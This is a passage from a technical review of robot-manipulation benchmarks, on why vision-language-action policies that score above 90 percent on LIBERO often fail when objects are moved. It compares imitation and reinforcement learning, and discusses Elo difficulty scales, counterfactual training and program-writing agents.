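LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus also move objects in different ways. Singh and Kanjilal explain that LIBERO-PRO's position test swaps the regions of fixed pairs of objects, so a policy that reaches for the familiar spot picks up the wrong object and fails. LIBERO-Plus's layout test includes both displaced targets and extra objects, and extra objects often leave the right movement unchanged. Fei and colleagues found that for five models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, extra objects lowered success only slightly, while displaced targets lowered it a lot. Averaging the two gives a score in between. If a policy succeeded 90 percent of the time with extra objects and 50 percent with displaced targets, for example, an equal mix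 would give 70 percent, close to π0's actual layout score.

Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 adjusted its reach when they shifted the target by 10 cm, but often went to the wrong object when they swapped two objects. The policy can handle a 10 cm shift by correcting a familiar movement, but a swap requires it to choose a different target.

Changing the arm's starting pose partly tests the same thing as moving an object. The conference supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) gives offsets of 0.1 to 0.5 in the arm's joint angles, or about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians. In LIBERO, a policy's actions are small changes to the gripper's current position and angle. If the gripper starts 5 cm further left and the policy outputs the same sequence of changes as in training, the gripper will close 5 cm to the left of the cup, just as if someone had moved the cup 5 cm to the right. On this reading,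 the large drops in success under new starting poses support Zhou and colleagues' finding about moved objects.

The two sets of results are more consistent than their rankings suggest. Success rates fell most when moving the camera, the arm or the target changed the link between what the models saw and how they had to move. They fell less when only colours, textures or backgrounds changed.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, with 13,200 disturbed rollouts per model. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent in clean conditions to 40–63 percent under disturbance. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, leaving models with an average of 33 percent of their clean success rate, while adding an object left them with 78 percent. None of the 22 disturbances moves the target object, so a model could do well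 on all of them without ever reaching for a new place.

### Clean and randomised scenes on one scale

By November 2026 the best policies were much stronger than those in the 2025 studies. To follow progress across benchmarks, Yang and colleagues combined 395,092 rollouts by 44 policies on LIBERO and SimplerEnv, which have one-arm tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, which use two-arm robots. Most of the policies are VLAs or world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. Three are large language models that control the robot through ordinary software and have had no robot training.

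RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks, each in a clean and a randomised version. The randomised version varies several things at once, including clutter, lighting and backgrounds, so its results do not separate the effect of placement from that of appearance.

Yang and colleagues put policies and tasks on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. A policy with level L attempts a task with difficulty β, and its probability of success P follows from

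P / (1 − P) = 10^((L − β) / 400)

The left-hand side is the odds of success. A policy whose level equals the task's difficulty has odds of 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance. A policy 400 points above the task's difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance.

The median task in RoboTwin 2.0 has a difficulty of 1524 in clean scenes and 1932 in randomised ones. The difference in odds is

10^((1932 − 1524) / 400) = 10^1.02 ≈ 10.5

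A policy at the same level in both settings therefore has about a tenth of the odds on the median randomised task. Comparing each task with its own randomised version gives a median difference of 424 points, or a factor of about 11.5. What that means for a success rate depends on where the policy starts:

| Success in the clean scene | Odds | Odds divided by 11.5 | Success in the randomised scene |
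|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 0.087 | 8 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 | 0.78 | 44 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 | 8.6 | 90 percent |

The same increase in difficulty lowers the success rate by 42 percentage points in the first row, 46 in the second and 9 in the third. A small drop can therefore mean either that the change was easy or that the policy was already close to perfect.

Randomising the scene made the task harder in all 69 pairs that Yang and colleagues compared. The median effect was smaller on the other benchmarks, at 256 points on RoboDojo (about 4 times lower odds of success) and 77 points on SimplerEnv (about 1.6 times lower).

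The 424-point drop is based on a few reference policies, mainly π0, π0.5, X-VLA and ACT. Yang and colleagues used them to set the two difficulty scales, assuming that on average they were equally capable in both settings. Other policies lost very different amounts. GigaBrain-0.7, from August 2026, lost 421 points less than the reference policies, so randomisation barely affected it on a typical task. FastWAM, from March, lost 612 points more. The RoboTwin 2.0 results thus show that a policy can do nearly as well in randomised scenes as in clean ones, but that a good clean score does not guarantee it.

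### RoboTwin 2.0, RoboDojo and the speed of saturation

The best average score on RoboTwin 2.0's randomised scenes stayed at 46 percent for more than a year after the benchmark came out, then rose to 76 percent between August and October 2026. This is the clearest sign that policies have become better at coping with altered scenes, and it makes the zero scores of 2025 a poor guide to the newest models. Singh and Kanjilal's imitation-trained policy also now has a total score of 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO. With swapped objects, it succeeds 94 percent of the time in the Object suite and about half the time in the Spatial and Long suites.

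Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50 percent on 90 percent of the tasks. A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish well between the best policies.

| Benchmark | Released | Median task difficulty | Months until saturated | Tasks where the best policy expects at least 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 1024 | At most 12 | 100 percent |
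| SimplerEnv | May 2024 | 1471 | 7 and 21, for its two robots | 100 percent |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | June 2025 | 1524 | 0 | 100 percent |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | June 2025 | 1932 | 16 | 96 percent |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 2250 | Not yet | 44 percent |

The randomised scenes of RoboTwin 2.0 count as saturated, even though the best policy still fails in about a quarter of rollouts.

RoboDojo is the hardest of the four benchmarks. Its 54 test cases measure generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended tasks, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. Within four months of its release, the best robot policy's average score rose from 21 to 42 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose language model with no robot training, scored 65 percent in November 2026. The open-ended tasks are the hardest, while scores on the generalisation tasks are close to the best robot policy's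 score.

The best policy's rating on RoboDojo has risen by about 730 Elo points a year since June 2026, roughly ten times its earlier pace. If that continues, the benchmark will be saturated around September 2027, with a 95 percent interval from April 2027 to January 2028. This forecast extrapolates from only a few months of progress, which can slow after early gains. On the randomised scenes of RoboTwin 2.0, the best policy gained only about 200 points a year over 16 months.

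A high score on one benchmark is still weak evidence of a high score on another. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97 percent of LIBERO rollouts but ranks 38th of the 44 policies overall, because its level on LIBERO is 657 points above its level on RoboDojo, a factor of about 44 in the odds. Yang and colleagues also tried to predict each policy's RoboTwin 2.0 score using only its LIBERO results. Their predictions missed by 12.9 points on average, while guessing the other policies' average score on each task missed by 10.1.

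## Why can a policy score above 90 percent and still fail when an object moves?

A policy can score highly by learning which movement goes with which task, without learning to find the object. Imitation learning trains it to match demonstrated movements. If a bottle stands in nearly the same place in all 50 demonstrations, reaching for the bottle and reaching for that place are the same movement, so the policy can match the demonstrations equally well by learning either one.

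### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Chen and colleagues make this precise with two idealised policies. Write s for what the robot observes, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement:

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

Here r(ℓ) is the object the instruction names, and g locates it in the current scene, so the grounded policy moves to wherever the bottle now stands. In the other formula, k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to the one given. The lookup policy performs the movement that went with that instruction, regardless of the scene.

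π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, the two VLAs in the study, learn by flow matching. The network starts from random noise a₀ and learns the velocity that turns it into a demonstrated movement. At each time t, the velocity with the lowest training error is an average over the demonstrations:

v*(a_t, t | s, ℓ) = E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ]

where a_t is the partly finished movement. If the instruction alone almost determines a, replacing s and ℓ with k(ℓ) barely changes this average. The lookup policy then has almost the same training error as the grounded one. The CoinRun policies that ran past the moved coin had learned from a similar ambiguity.

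LIBERO's demonstrations come close to this condition. Chen and colleagues compared each ordinary test layout with the nearest training layout and found that the objects were typically within 0.3 to 1.7 cm of their training positions, depending on the suite.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25, 50 and 100 percent of LIBERO's demonstrations, for the same number of training steps each time. In every suite, success with swapped objects stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. Further RL practice in the original scenes barely changed it.

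### What the arm does when it fails

If a policy relies on looking up movements from training, its failures should resemble those movements. Chen and colleagues altered LIBERO tasks by moving objects or changing words in the instruction, then labelled 381 rollouts of π0.5 by what the arm did.

| What the arm did | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the original task's movement | 200 | 52 percent |
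| Performed the movement of another training task | 59 | 15 percent |
| Joined pieces of several familiar movements | 5 | 1 percent |
| Did what the altered task required, at least approximately | 101 | 27 percent |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 | 4 percent |

Of the rollouts, 69 percent followed a familiar behaviour. A second person labelled 117 of them and agreed with the first labeller 91 percent of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar. Results for GR00T-N1.7 were similar, with 73 percent of rollouts familiar and 14 percent correct or nearly correct.

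These percentages depend on which alterations the researchers chose. A familiar movement could still succeed when the target moved only 10 cm or when the instruction described its location in different words. Without those tests, the share of rollouts in which π0.5 made a familiar movement rises to 87 percent (of 291 rollouts).

Tests with shifted and swapped targets show that π0.5 uses its cameras to correct its reach, but goes for whatever object is near the expected place. The arm followed a 10 cm shift in 25 of 30 rollouts. After a swap, it kept its old choice in 25 of 30 and acted correctly in only three. Chen and colleagues then combined the two changes by putting the wrong object 10 cm from the target's usual place, and the arm picked up that object in all nine rollouts.

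A swap alone does not show whether the policy uses the instruction or the general look of the scene to decide where it expects an object to be. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes the two by requesting a different object. Policies of the π family went to where the newly requested object had been during training, so they were getting the location from the instruction.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) found a different shortcut in a fine-tuned policy that puts a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers named a different fruit in the instruction, the arm still reached for the original one in all 10 rollouts. When they kept the instruction the same and made the target swap places with another fruit, the arm grasped the target in only 3 of 18 rollouts. The policy seems to have memorised the layout and ignored the instruction.

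In most LIBERO suites, either the instruction or the layout is enough to identify the task, so a policy can learn to rely on either. A policy that relies on the layout can score above 90 percent and still fail when an object moves. In the Goal suite, however, all ten tasks share a scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

### Redirecting the arm from inside the network

Chen and colleagues also looked inside the network for evidence of which task the policy had selected. In π0.5, one part converts the images and the instruction into a large set of numbers, and a second part reads those numbers to produce the movement. The researchers took 45 Goal rollouts in which the arm had performed the wrong training task, and compared the stored numbers with those that each of the ten training instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 cases, the closest match was the task the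 arm had performed. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22.

To test whether these numbers influence the arm, the researchers replaced them throughout a rollout with numbers from another task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. A similar replacement in GR00T-N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 rollouts.

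No rollout completed the other task. The inserted numbers came from that task's opening scene and never changed, so the policy had no visual feedback on its actions. These numbers also mixed visual information with the instruction, so the experiment shows that this internal state influences the choice of target but does not isolate the effect of language.

### How little a high LIBERO score requires

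Jiang and colleagues asked how simple a policy could be and still score well. Their probe has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It combines a pretrained image network with a small network that outputs actions, and it has had no large-scale robot training. For LIBERO and CALVIN, it receives a learned label for each task instead of the instruction.

| Benchmark | Probe | Best published score without RL fine-tuning |
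|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0 percent | 99.8 percent |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0 percent | 100.0 percent |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8 percent | 99.5 percent |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4 percent | 98.8 percent |
| CALVIN, tested in a new scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4 percent | 96.1 percent |
| RoboCasa, kitchen tasks | 18.8 percent | 79.2 percent |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.0 percent | 97.9 percent |

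The RoboTwin 2.0 scores come from a protocol whose training data includes 500 randomised demonstrations per task. On SimplerEnv, the probe did receive a numerical encoding of the instruction as input, because the training instructions there do not form a small fixed set.

Jiang and colleagues tuned a separate probe for each LIBERO suite and reported its best checkpoint, which they chose on the test tasks because LIBERO has no validation set. This raised the average to 97.6 percent, from 95.1 percent for the final checkpoints. By either measure, a policy can score highly on LIBERO without understanding language. Jiang and colleagues do not conclude that high-scoring VLAs lack this ability. They compare LIBERO to a written driving test, which people can pass by memorising the answers, though many who pass can drive.

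The probe still learns a controller, but a policy can do well without learning one. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) tests policies that search the demonstrations for the moments most similar to the present one and reuse the recorded actions. A simple version was competitive with several VLAs on LIBERO. A version that combines several kinds of input lost less performance on LIBERO-Plus than any other policy in the study, even though retrieval can only reuse stored movements. This suggests that stored movements still work under many of LIBERO-Plus's alterations. *MINERVA* (2026) takes memorisation as its starting point, replaces the instruction with a task number, and tests how small a network can be and still solve LIBERO.

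A policy can also score well by training on starting positions almost identical to those in the test. SimplerEnv's official WidowX test has four tasks, each with 24 fixed starting states. For each task, Jiang and colleagues trained a 22-million-parameter policy on 120 scripted demonstrations, five around each starting state, with objects at most a few millimetres from their official positions. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts, compared with 92 for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad robot training.

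### Moving blocks within the training range

Jiang and colleagues then moved objects within the range of the training data. On CALVIN, they replaced the official test's fixed block poses with poses drawn from the training range, and all three policies they tested scored lower.

| Policy | Tasks completed, official poses | Tasks completed, new poses | Full chains of five, official | Full chains of five, new |
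|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9 percent | 45.9 percent |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1 percent | 29.6 percent |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9 percent | 14.5 percent |

New task sequences from the official generator, which keeps the fixed poses, changed the average by at most 0.11 tasks, so the change in poses caused most of the drop.

Jiang and colleagues call this overfitting to a narrow test and note that later policies lost more in absolute terms. The proportional losses are similar, though, at 25 percent for X-VLA, 23 percent for GR-1 and 21 percent for RoboFlamingo. The same pattern could appear if the official poses were easier. Either way, the official score overstates how well a policy handles blocks across the range it trained on.

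On SimplerEnv's block-stacking task, the researchers made three changes that also occur in the training data: they reversed the instruction from green on yellow to yellow on green, raised the blocks onto supports, or sampled new positions for the blocks and the arm. The table gives success rates in percent over 288 rollouts.

| Test | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | X-VLA | Dexbotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
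| Official test | 20.8 | 25.3 | 59.7 | 44.8 |
| Reversed instruction | 9.7 | 16.0 | 53.1 | 47.6 |
| Raised blocks | 22.2 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 27.4 |
| New positions | 10.8 | 16.0 | 55.6 | 38.9 |

New positions cut CogACT-Base's success rate roughly in half. X-VLA and Dexbotic dropped four to six points, which is within the margin of error, but they did much worse with raised blocks. The benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so Jiang and colleagues suspect that the policies assume every block sits on the table.

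### When is a higher score a real improvement?

Near the top of LIBERO, papers often claim progress on the strength of a few extra successes. Jiang and colleagues tested such claims by treating the two policies as if they had run from the same starting states. For success-or-failure tasks their statistic is

Z = L / √( S/(S − 1) · Σ_t (s_t − d_t²/S) )

L is the new policy's total number of extra successes, and S is the number of rollouts per task. For task t, s_t is the number of rollouts in which the two policies had different results, and d_t is the new policy's net gain. An improvement is significant at the 5 percent level if Z exceeds about 1.645.

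Most papers publish only the difference between two average success rates. Suppose a suite has ten tasks with 50 rollouts each, and the older policy succeeds in 485 of the 500, or 97 percent. If the new policy succeeds in 488 and only three rollouts differ, all on one task, the test statistic Z is 1.77 and the gain is statistically significant. If instead the new policy solves all 15 rollouts that the old one failed but fails 12 others, Z is about 0.57 and the gain is not significant. The published averages are the same in both cases. In this example, a gain of one or two successes is never significant and a gain of eight or more always is. For gains in between, significance depends on the results of individual rollouts, which most papers don't publish.

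By this method, 19.8 percent of the record claims on LIBERO and 19.7 percent on SimplerEnv are provably significant, compared with 53.3 percent on RoboCasa and 73.7 percent on RoboTwin 2.0. The other claims may be real improvements, but this can't be established from the published numbers. Fewer papers report on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so scores there are further apart and easier to distinguish. Publishing the result of every rollout would settle many of the unclear cases.

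### Is a swapped object a fair test?

Jiang and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus alter scenes beyond the training range, so a lower score there might reflect weak generalisation to new conditions rather than overfitting to the benchmark. Measurements by Chen and colleagues support the claim that LIBERO-PRO's swapped scenes are well outside the training data. In those scenes, objects were typically an average of 6 to 14 cm from their positions in the nearest training layout.

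LIBERO's training range is so narrow that almost any visible move puts an object outside it. A test confined to that range cannot distinguish a policy that finds the bottle from one that has memorised its position. Swapping objects' positions is also a smaller change than the distances suggest, because the objects and places are familiar and only the combination is new, similar to what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation.

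The test can also be solved, since the target is in view, the instruction names it, and some policies now succeed in more than 90 percent of the Object suite's swapped scenes. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite both benchmarks as evidence that a high score on a narrow test does not show equal performance under broad variation. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to treating a score of zero as proof that a model has overfitted. A zero is still evidence that the model, as trained, does not pick the named object when that object has been moved. Whether the same network could learn to do so depends on its training data.

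### Showing one instruction in several layouts

Chen and colleagues changed the data so that the instruction no longer determined the movement. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, pairs each demonstration with another that has the same instruction but needs a different movement. In LIBERO they mirrored or shifted the scene, transformed the gripper's path to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the replays that succeeded. Each training step then adds the errors on both members of a pair:

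L = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

The first attempt on the Object suite, which mirrored the scenes front to back, cut success on the original tasks from 94 to 24 percent. The mirrored scenes looked much like the originals on camera but required different movements, so the policy could not tell which movement to make. Mirroring the scenes left to right, or adding a shift, made them distinguishable from the originals and restored the original performance.

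| LIBERO-PRO suite, swapped objects | Standard training, percent | Varied and paired demonstrations, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 74.4 |
| Object | 38.3 | 70.8 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 55.5 |
| Long | 12.7 | 34.7 |

Both columns show averages over three training runs of π0.5. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, and pairing them added 2 to 5 points in three suites. CALVIN's demonstrations already show the same instructions in differently arranged scenes, and there pairing alone raised the share of completed five-task chains from 58 to 76 percent. The CALVIN result comes from a single training run.

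The clearest evidence comes from a physical UR5e arm that puts cans, a sweet and a cube in a box. Each policy learned by imitation from 400 demonstrations, which were either all in one layout or split among four.

| Training data | Familiar positions | New positions | Two cans swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 20 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 12 of 14 |
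| Four layouts, paired | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 20 of 20 |

One of the four layouts matched the swapped arrangement, so for the last column the researchers retrained the four-layout policies without that layout. All the policies used the same base model and number of demonstrations, so the variety of layouts explains most of the difference on new positions. The policy trained on one layout scored perfectly on familiar positions without learning to reach for the object elsewhere.

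Paired training fixes this failure only where the training data varies. After paired training, π0.5 still picked up the black bowl in the Spatial suite when the instruction named another object, because every Spatial instruction in training had mentioned that bowl.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, changed the order of training instead. They trained the part of the VLA that produces movements first without language instructions, then with them. Their best version averaged 27 percent on LIBERO-PRO's moved-object tests, compared with about 21 percent for π0.5's published scores, but it did worse than π0.5 on the Goal suite.

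### RageVLA: random layouts and a list of positions

Singh and Kanjilal varied object placement much more. They cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases such as approaching, grasping and carrying, and attached each phase to the object it acts on. They then put the objects in random places at random angles, moved the gripper's path along with them, and kept the movements that succeeded in simulation, which gave them 132,610 training trajectories. Their policy, RageVLA, also receives a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate vision module estimates from the camera image with a median error under 3 mm.

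To test whether RageVLA uses this list, the researchers gave each object on it the next object's position and left the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent in LIBERO's original Object layouts, where a memorised movement would work best, and from 96.5 to 3 percent in swapped layouts. RageVLA therefore acts on the positions it receives.

The researchers also moved the target by measured distances and ran π0.5 in the same setup. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 rollouts.

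| Target moved by | RageVLA, along x | π0.5, along x | RageVLA, along y | π0.5, along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98.0 | 91.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| 14 cm | 88.0 | 59.5 | 94.0 | 61.0 |
| 21 cm | 90.5 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 18.5 |
| 28 cm | 86.5 | 10.5 | 49.5 | 7.0 |

When the shift was 28 cm along y, 20 of the 200 rollouts were impossible because the test had moved the basket off the table. Excluding those, RageVLA's success rate is 55 percent.

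These tests also show that one step of 0.1 in LIBERO-PRO's files, which don't define their distance units, is 7 cm. OpenVLA and π0 therefore failed beyond 14 cm (0.2 units), not 20 cm. π0.5 still succeeds in most rollouts at 14 cm and then declines steadily with distance, which fits a policy that adjusts a familiar reach by sight.

RageVLA and π0.5 differ in both training data and input, and Singh and Kanjilal did not measure the effect of each difference separately. Their random training layouts also cover most of the table, so a moved object is no longer outside the training range. RageVLA's success shows that a policy can learn to find objects anywhere within the range it has practised, but does not show that it can extrapolate beyond that range.

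Training RageVLA on moved objects did not make it tolerant of altered ones. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary colours or textures, and when objects had a new appearance or size, RageVLA averaged 72 percent across the four suites, compared with 96 percent for π0.5. In the Long suite it scored 45 percent, compared with 92 percent for π0.5.

### Agents that write a program for each task

A program can avoid lookup by making the object's position a variable. For example, it can find the bottle, compute a grasp and move there. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes such programs using ready-made tools for vision, grasping and motion planning. The model runs its program in 15 practice layouts, inspects records of each step, repairs the faults and saves useful repairs for later tasks. The finished program then runs unchanged in 50 new layouts.

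With Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, ASPIRE averages 99 percent success over 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects or changed goals. Success depended heavily on the language model, ranging on the ten Goal tasks with moved objects from 15 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to 99 percent with Opus 5.5, which cost about $18 per task.

In one of these tasks, the robot has to push a plate, and the altered layout puts a bowl in front of the plate and a box in its path. The program written by the older Claude Opus 4.6 pushed without moving the plate and never succeeded. Opus 5.5's program first cleared away the bowl and the box, and it succeeded in 84 percent of rollouts.

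The model practises on other layouts of the same altered task, so these scores are not zero-shot. VLAs such as π0.5 get no practice in altered scenes. Lu and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 without practice on LIBERO-PRO's Long suite, using repairs saved from other tasks. It succeeded 23 percent of the time with moved objects and 38 percent with changed tasks.

The agent in *RAPID* (2026) debugs in only one layout per task. The paper reports that it had the best result in five of six LIBERO-PRO settings in its own comparison, which included ASPIRE. An earlier agent, in *CaP-X* (2026), did only about as well as π0.5 when objects moved.

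Programs can overfit to object positions too. The coding agent in *RHO* (2026) added a grasping routine with hand-fitted settings, which failed when the target was in a different position. The agent's success rate on the Object suite's swapped scenes was 12 percent, compared with 22 percent for the CaP-X agent.

Much of the agents' success also depends on their tools. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) removes the high-level robot skills and makes general-purpose agents issue the arm's basic commands directly. The agents, including the best one, GPT-6 Astra, do well on perception and easy short tasks but much worse on hard or long ones.

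## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Most of the policies that failed on moved objects in LIBERO had learned by imitation, but the evidence that RL generalises better is mixed. RL-trained policies handle moved objects better when object positions also varied during training, but RL in nearly fixed scenes has left the failures almost unchanged.

### Why trial and error might help, and why it might not

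An imitation-trained policy learns only from states that the demonstrator visited. A small error takes the arm off the demonstrated path, where the policy has less training data, so its next error tends to be larger. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. An RL policy trains on the states that its own errors lead to. If it misses a grasp, tries again and succeeds, the reward makes that recovery more likely next time.

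A robot also moves objects as it practises, so it learns to handle them in new positions. This is why CausalWorld policies trained from a single starting scene could still push a block that started elsewhere. An arm that knocks over or drops a cup gets similar practice.

The reason for doubt is that RL maximises the average return over the training contexts only. Suppose a bottle always starts within a centimetre of the same point. A policy that locates the bottle and a policy that replays a memorised reach both succeed, so they earn the same return. RL methods such as PPO adjust a policy along the gradient

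∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | o_t, ℓ) · A_t ]

where o_t is the observation, ℓ the instruction, and A_t the advantage, which measures how much better action a_t turned out than the policy's average. If the memorised reach always succeeds, every outcome is about as good as expected. A_t is then close to zero, and training has no reason to replace the memorised reach. CoinRun's policies ignored the moved coin for a similar reason.

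### A pick-and-place comparison with varied scenes

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with imitation on one task. A simulated WidowX arm in ManiSkill has to put an object on a yellow plate, using one camera image and a written instruction. At each reset in training, the simulator picks one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, and puts the object and plate at random positions inside a rectangle on the table.

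Both policies started from the VLA OpenVLA. A motion planner, a program that computes paths for the arm, produced the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tried up to 64,000 demonstrations, but performance stopped improving at about 16,000, so they used the 16,000-demonstration policy for the comparison. The RL policy was warmed up on only 140 demonstrations, then trained with PPO. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. PPO also beat two RL methods borrowed from language-model training, so the results below describe PPO rather than RL in general.

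Liu and colleagues then changed one aspect of the task at a time, in three groups:

- **Vision:** five new table surfaces, or shifting textures laid over the objects and arm or over the whole image.
- **Semantics:** nine new objects, 16 new receptacles, 16 new wordings of the instruction, and scenes with a second object or receptacle.
- **Execution:** new positions for the object and plate, a random starting pose for the arm, or an object that moves during the rollout.

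In the new-position test, the simulator placed the object and plate in a square frame around the training rectangle, so the test is out-of-distribution. In the moving-object test, it moved the object to a random place on the table at the fifth time step. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the tests, averaged over three random seeds.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|
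| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| New object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Two new objects, one named in the instruction | 29.7 | 57.8 |
| New positions for object and plate | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the rollout | 28.6 | 74.5 |

PPO was ahead in every row, but it also led by 15.7 points under training conditions, so part of its lead elsewhere reflects a better policy overall. Comparing the odds of success is one way to allow for this. The PPO policy's odds were 4.2 times the supervised policy's under training conditions, 7.7 times with a new arm pose and 7.3 times when the object moved during the rollout. RL therefore helped more in the two changed conditions than under training conditions.

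With new starting positions, PPO's lead grew from 16 to 24 percentage points, though the odds ratio fell to 3.2. The PPO policy is still the better choice when objects stand outside the training rectangle. But this result alone is weak evidence that RL makes policies especially good at extrapolating.

In the rollouts, the PPO policy recovered from failed grasps and followed objects that moved, which it seems to have learned from RL. The supervised policy carried on with its original movement. During training, the PPO policy's movements covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles, while the supervised policy's stayed close to the planner's paths. The planner never had to recover from a mistake, so its demonstrations contained no corrections to imitate. Liu and colleagues note that human demonstrations vary more than planned ones, which might narrow the gap.

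RL had no similar advantage when appearance changed. On a new table surface, the supervised policy kept 92 percent of its training success rate and the PPO policy kept 90 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither method produces visual robustness beyond the variation present in training.

### The 2026 reproduction

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and obtained similar results for PPO. Their supervised policy was stronger than the original, although they trained it on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped much earlier. They also tried starting PPO from that policy, and keeping PPO close to it during early training. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last three columns are averages over the same groups of tests.

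| Policy | Training conditions | Execution | Semantics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 67 | 62 | 65 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 82 | 75 | 76 |
| PPO started from the supervised policy, 1 million steps | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 |
| PPO kept close to the supervised policy, 1 million steps | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

After 1 million steps, PPO scored 7 points below supervised fine-tuning under training conditions but 21 points above it on the execution tests, so greater skill in the training scenes can't explain its lead there. On the vision tests, the supervised policy came within two points of the fully trained PPO policy, compared with an average gap of about 12 points in the original study. Much of RL's apparent advantage on changed appearances therefore came from the original study's weaker supervised baseline.

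The fourth row matters for anyone who adds RL after imitation. Its policy had the same PPO training in the same varied scenes as the policy in the second row, but scored 51 percent on execution instead of 67. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a policy that has already fitted the demonstrations closely is harder to adapt.

The last row shows that demonstrations need not have this effect. Here PPO started from the lightly trained model, with an added penalty for choosing actions very different from the supervised policy's. The penalty stayed at full strength for 100,000 steps and fell to zero by 300,000. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as the 2-million-step PPO policy with half the practice. Some of these configurations had only one training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

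### RL in nearly fixed scenes

Chen and colleagues ran RL in LIBERO, where the objects hardly move between training layouts. They started with π0.5 policies already trained by imitation and ran PPO for 40 epochs in the standard scenes, rewarding the policies for completing the standard instructions. During PPO training, with random exploration, the success rate rose from about 80 to 88 percent.

They then tested the policies on LIBERO-PRO, before and after the RL stage. The table gives success rates in percent, each measured over 500 rollouts. "Standard" policies imitated LIBERO's original demonstrations. "Varied" policies also imitated mirrored and shifted versions, trained in pairs.

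| Suite | Standard, swapped objects | Standard, changed task | Varied, swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55.4 → 55.4 | 21.2 → 20.2 | 72.8 → 75.0 |
| Object | 23.8 → 22.4 | 16.6 → 16.8 | 67.4 → 68.4 |
| Goal | 40.2 → 40.4 | 19.4 → 16.4 | 55.0 → 54.6 |
| Long | 15.2 → 16.0 | 15.0 → 18.8 | 31.6 → 23.6 |

Every score for the standard policies stayed within 4 points of its starting value, which is about the margin of error for 500 rollouts. Practice made the policies more reliable in familiar layouts but did not teach them to find objects elsewhere, as the argument about reward predicts. The varied policy lost 8 points on the Long suite, which is more than chance variation between rollouts would explain, though it could still be due to chance in the single training run.

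This doesn't prove that RL can't correct a memorised reach. The standard policies already succeeded in 90 to 98 percent of ordinary rollouts, so RL had few failures to learn from. The RL stage was also fairly short. The published hyperparameters for *π_RL*, the framework Chen and colleagues used, list 500 training epochs for LIBERO.

The framework's usual training method may also limit what RL can change. It freezes the part of the network that interprets images and instructions, and trains only the part that produces movements. Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the frozen part largely determines which object the arm reaches for. If so, RL could improve the grasp but do little to change the target.

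### Tests of π_RL on ManiSkill, CALVIN and Meta-World

PPO requires the probability that the policy would choose each action, which flow matching does not readily provide. *π_RL* solves this problem by adding random noise while the policy generates a movement. Its two versions, Flow-SDE and Flow-Noise, add the noise in different ways.

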